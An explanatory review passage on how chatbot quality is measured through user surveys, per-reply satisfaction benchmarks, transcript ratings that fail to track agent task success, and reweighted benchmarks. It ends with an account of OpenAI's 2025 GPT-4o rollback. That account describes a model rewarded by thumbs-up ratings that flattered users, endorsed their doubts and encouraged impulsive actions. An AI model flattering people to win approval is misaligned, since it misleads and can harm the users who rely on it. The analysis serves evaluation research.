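For their survey *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) asked chatbot users to rate the services they used on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude averaged 3.80, ChatGPT 3.78 and DeepSeek 3.78, with no statistically significant differences between them. Gemini averaged 3.51 and Llama 2.95.

The survey had 388 responses in late 2025, and the ratings come from a later group of 237. Only 45 people rated Claude and 40 rated DeepSeek. The margin of error for the difference between Claude and ChatGPT is about ±0.35 points, so the tie doesn't show that people like them equally. Awan and colleagues recruited respondents mainly through technology forums on Reddit and professional networks, and about 80% used a chatbot daily. Respondents also rated whole services, including the interface, speed and usage limits. The most important reason people gave for using ChatGPT was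 its interface.

Experience with other services seemed to affect satisfaction more than the choice among the top three. People whose first chatbot was ChatGPT gave it 4.16 on average, while those who had started with another gave it 2.82, so satisfaction scores depend partly on who is answering. The gap might come from habit or different expectations, or people who sought alternatives may have been harder to please from the start.

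Of 170 people who described their biggest frustration, 38 mentioned made-up information, 26 mentioned refusals or filtering, and 13 mentioned long-windedness. Only 5 complained that the chatbot agreed with them when it should have corrected them. This could mean that such agreement is rare, or that users seldom notice or mind it.

Ratings of single replies avoid some of these problems. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses conversations in which 90 Chinese speakers, many of them students, chatted with an assistant about recipes, gifts, travel or learning a skill, and rated each of its replies from 1 to 5. The benchmark uses the resulting 6,474 ratings to test how well a language model can predict satisfaction.

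LLM judges that knew nothing about the user did poorly, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.21 with the user's own ratings. The correlation rose to 0.36 when the judge received a model-written summary of the user's ratings from other kinds of task and its scores were adjusted to match how generously that user usually rated. The summary described what separated a 3 from a 4 and a 4 from a 5 for that person.

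Part of the improvement may come from knowing how generously each user scores. A much simpler method, which reused the user's scores for similar past replies, reached 0.33. Knowing that one person usually gives 5s and another 3s improves the correlation across all users, but it doesn't help a developer decide which of two replies either person would prefer. The judges were based on a small model, Qwen3-8B, and stronger judges may do better.

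The researchers used their best predictor to rank newer chatbots by their replies to 300 saved conversation turns, and Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked highest. But the original users never saw these replies, so the ranking is only a prediction, and the predictor's correlation with real ratings was only 0.36.

### Whether the task succeeded

A user can be pleased with a conversation that achieved nothing. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) measured how often this might happen with customer-service agents, language models that can look up and change records. Their main test, τ²-bench, has tasks such as returning an order or changing a flight. A language model plays the customer, and a program then checks whether the agent made the right changes to the database.

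Three people read 150 of these conversations without knowing the outcomes and rated each for satisfaction, respect, clarity, perceived helpfulness and whether they would return. All five ratings had correlations with success between -0.17 and +0.17. The correlation for satisfaction was -0.15, with a 95% interval from about -0.30 to +0.01, which rules out a strong positive link.

The agent failed in 23 of the 40 conversations that satisfied the raters (57.5%). It failed in 57.3% of the whole sample, so it was no more likely to have succeeded when the raters were satisfied. Carelessness probably doesn't explain this, because the three raters agreed well with one another (0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement).

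Like preference annotators, these raters read someone else's conversation and judged it by its text. A real customer would eventually notice that the refund hadn't arrived or that their flight hadn't been changed, so a rating given a week later would probably match actual success more closely. GAUGE is therefore strong evidence about judgments made from transcripts, but weaker evidence about the satisfaction of real users.

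Bodhwani and colleagues also looked at mathematics tutoring, where the people in the conversations gave the ratings. Of 31 conversations rated at least 8 out of 10, 12 had ended with a wrong answer. That is worrying, but it doesn't show whether higher ratings went with correct answers, because that depends on how often lower-rated conversations also ended with a wrong answer.

In another experiment, the researchers damaged an agent, for example by cutting off its replies or limiting how many steps it could take. Its success rate fell from 66% to 5%, but satisfaction ratings barely changed. Among the damaged versions' conversations, the one people rated highest broke off in the middle of the task.

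An LLM judge did better when it had more to go on than the chat text. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 the customer's goal and a record of the agent's actions, and asked it to prioritize task resolution and company policy. Of the conversations it accepted, 20% had failed, compared with 40% of all conversations in that larger set. When the same model played a shopper who saw only the chat text, 33% of the conversations it liked had failed.

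The better-informed judge also ranked 25 versions of the agents in nearly the same order as the database checks did, with a correlation of 0.94. But when two agents' success rates were within 10 percentage points, it ranked the worse one higher 31% of the time, compared with less than 1% when the rates were far apart. Policies trained on the same preference data with two similar methods are likely to have success rates this close.

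### Predicting preferences from exam questions

Standard benchmarks measure a kind of success, since a program can check the answers to their questions. In *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) tested whether such benchmarks can predict which models people prefer if some questions count more than others.

A benchmark normally gives every question equal weight. The method learns a weight for each question, adds up the weights of the questions each model answered correctly, and compares the models' totals. Suppose model A answers only the first of two questions correctly and model B only the second. With equal weights, they tie. If people prefer B, training raises the weight of the second question and lowers that of the first. The loss has the same form as the reward-model loss, with these totals in place of reward scores.

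The researchers used more than 4,000 models and about 21,000 questions on subjects such as mathematics, science and reasoning. They learned the weights from small and medium-sized models, then predicted which of two models with at least 70 billion parameters ranked higher for helpfulness:

| Source of the helpfulness ranking | Equal weights | Best single task | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
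| Reward model ArmoRM | 54.2% | 67.5% | 77.8% |
| A GPT-2 reward model | 48.0% | 62.1% | 62.0% |

With equal weights, the questions predicted the rankings barely better than chance. Learned weights improved the predictions for both rankings, but for the second they did no better than the single most predictive task.

The researchers ranked the language models using reward models' scores of their replies in place of human preferences. A benchmark adjusted in this way predicts the reward model's scores, including any bias toward long or agreeable replies. Using real preferences would be difficult because the method needed about 1,000 ranked models to work well, and the 2025 audit of Chatbot Arena covered only 243. Twenty well-chosen models would have been enough, but choosing them required knowledge that a developer wouldn't have in advance.

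### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and had to withdraw it within days, even though the company had evidence from real users before the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the company thought was useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

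Before its release, the update did well on OpenAI's own test sets, and the small share of users who got it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' doubts and released the update.

The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT every week.

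OpenAI believes several changes in the update combined to cause the problem. Users' ratings can favour agreeable replies, and the new signals weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The chatbot's memory of earlier conversations may also have contributed in some cases. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that separates the causes, so the thumbs-based reward probably contributed but hasn't been shown to be the only cause.

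The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this error. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two replies, and how much people used the model. If users tend to give a thumbs-up to flattery, a model trained on those ratings will flatter more, and a test that counts them will show an improvement. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good.

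OpenAI gave no figures for the A/B test, and the update changed several things at once, so the episode doesn't measure how much preference training helps or harms users. A company could measure that by randomly assigning users to the same model with or without preference training, then checking a week or two later whether their bookings, code or essays had turned out as they wanted.
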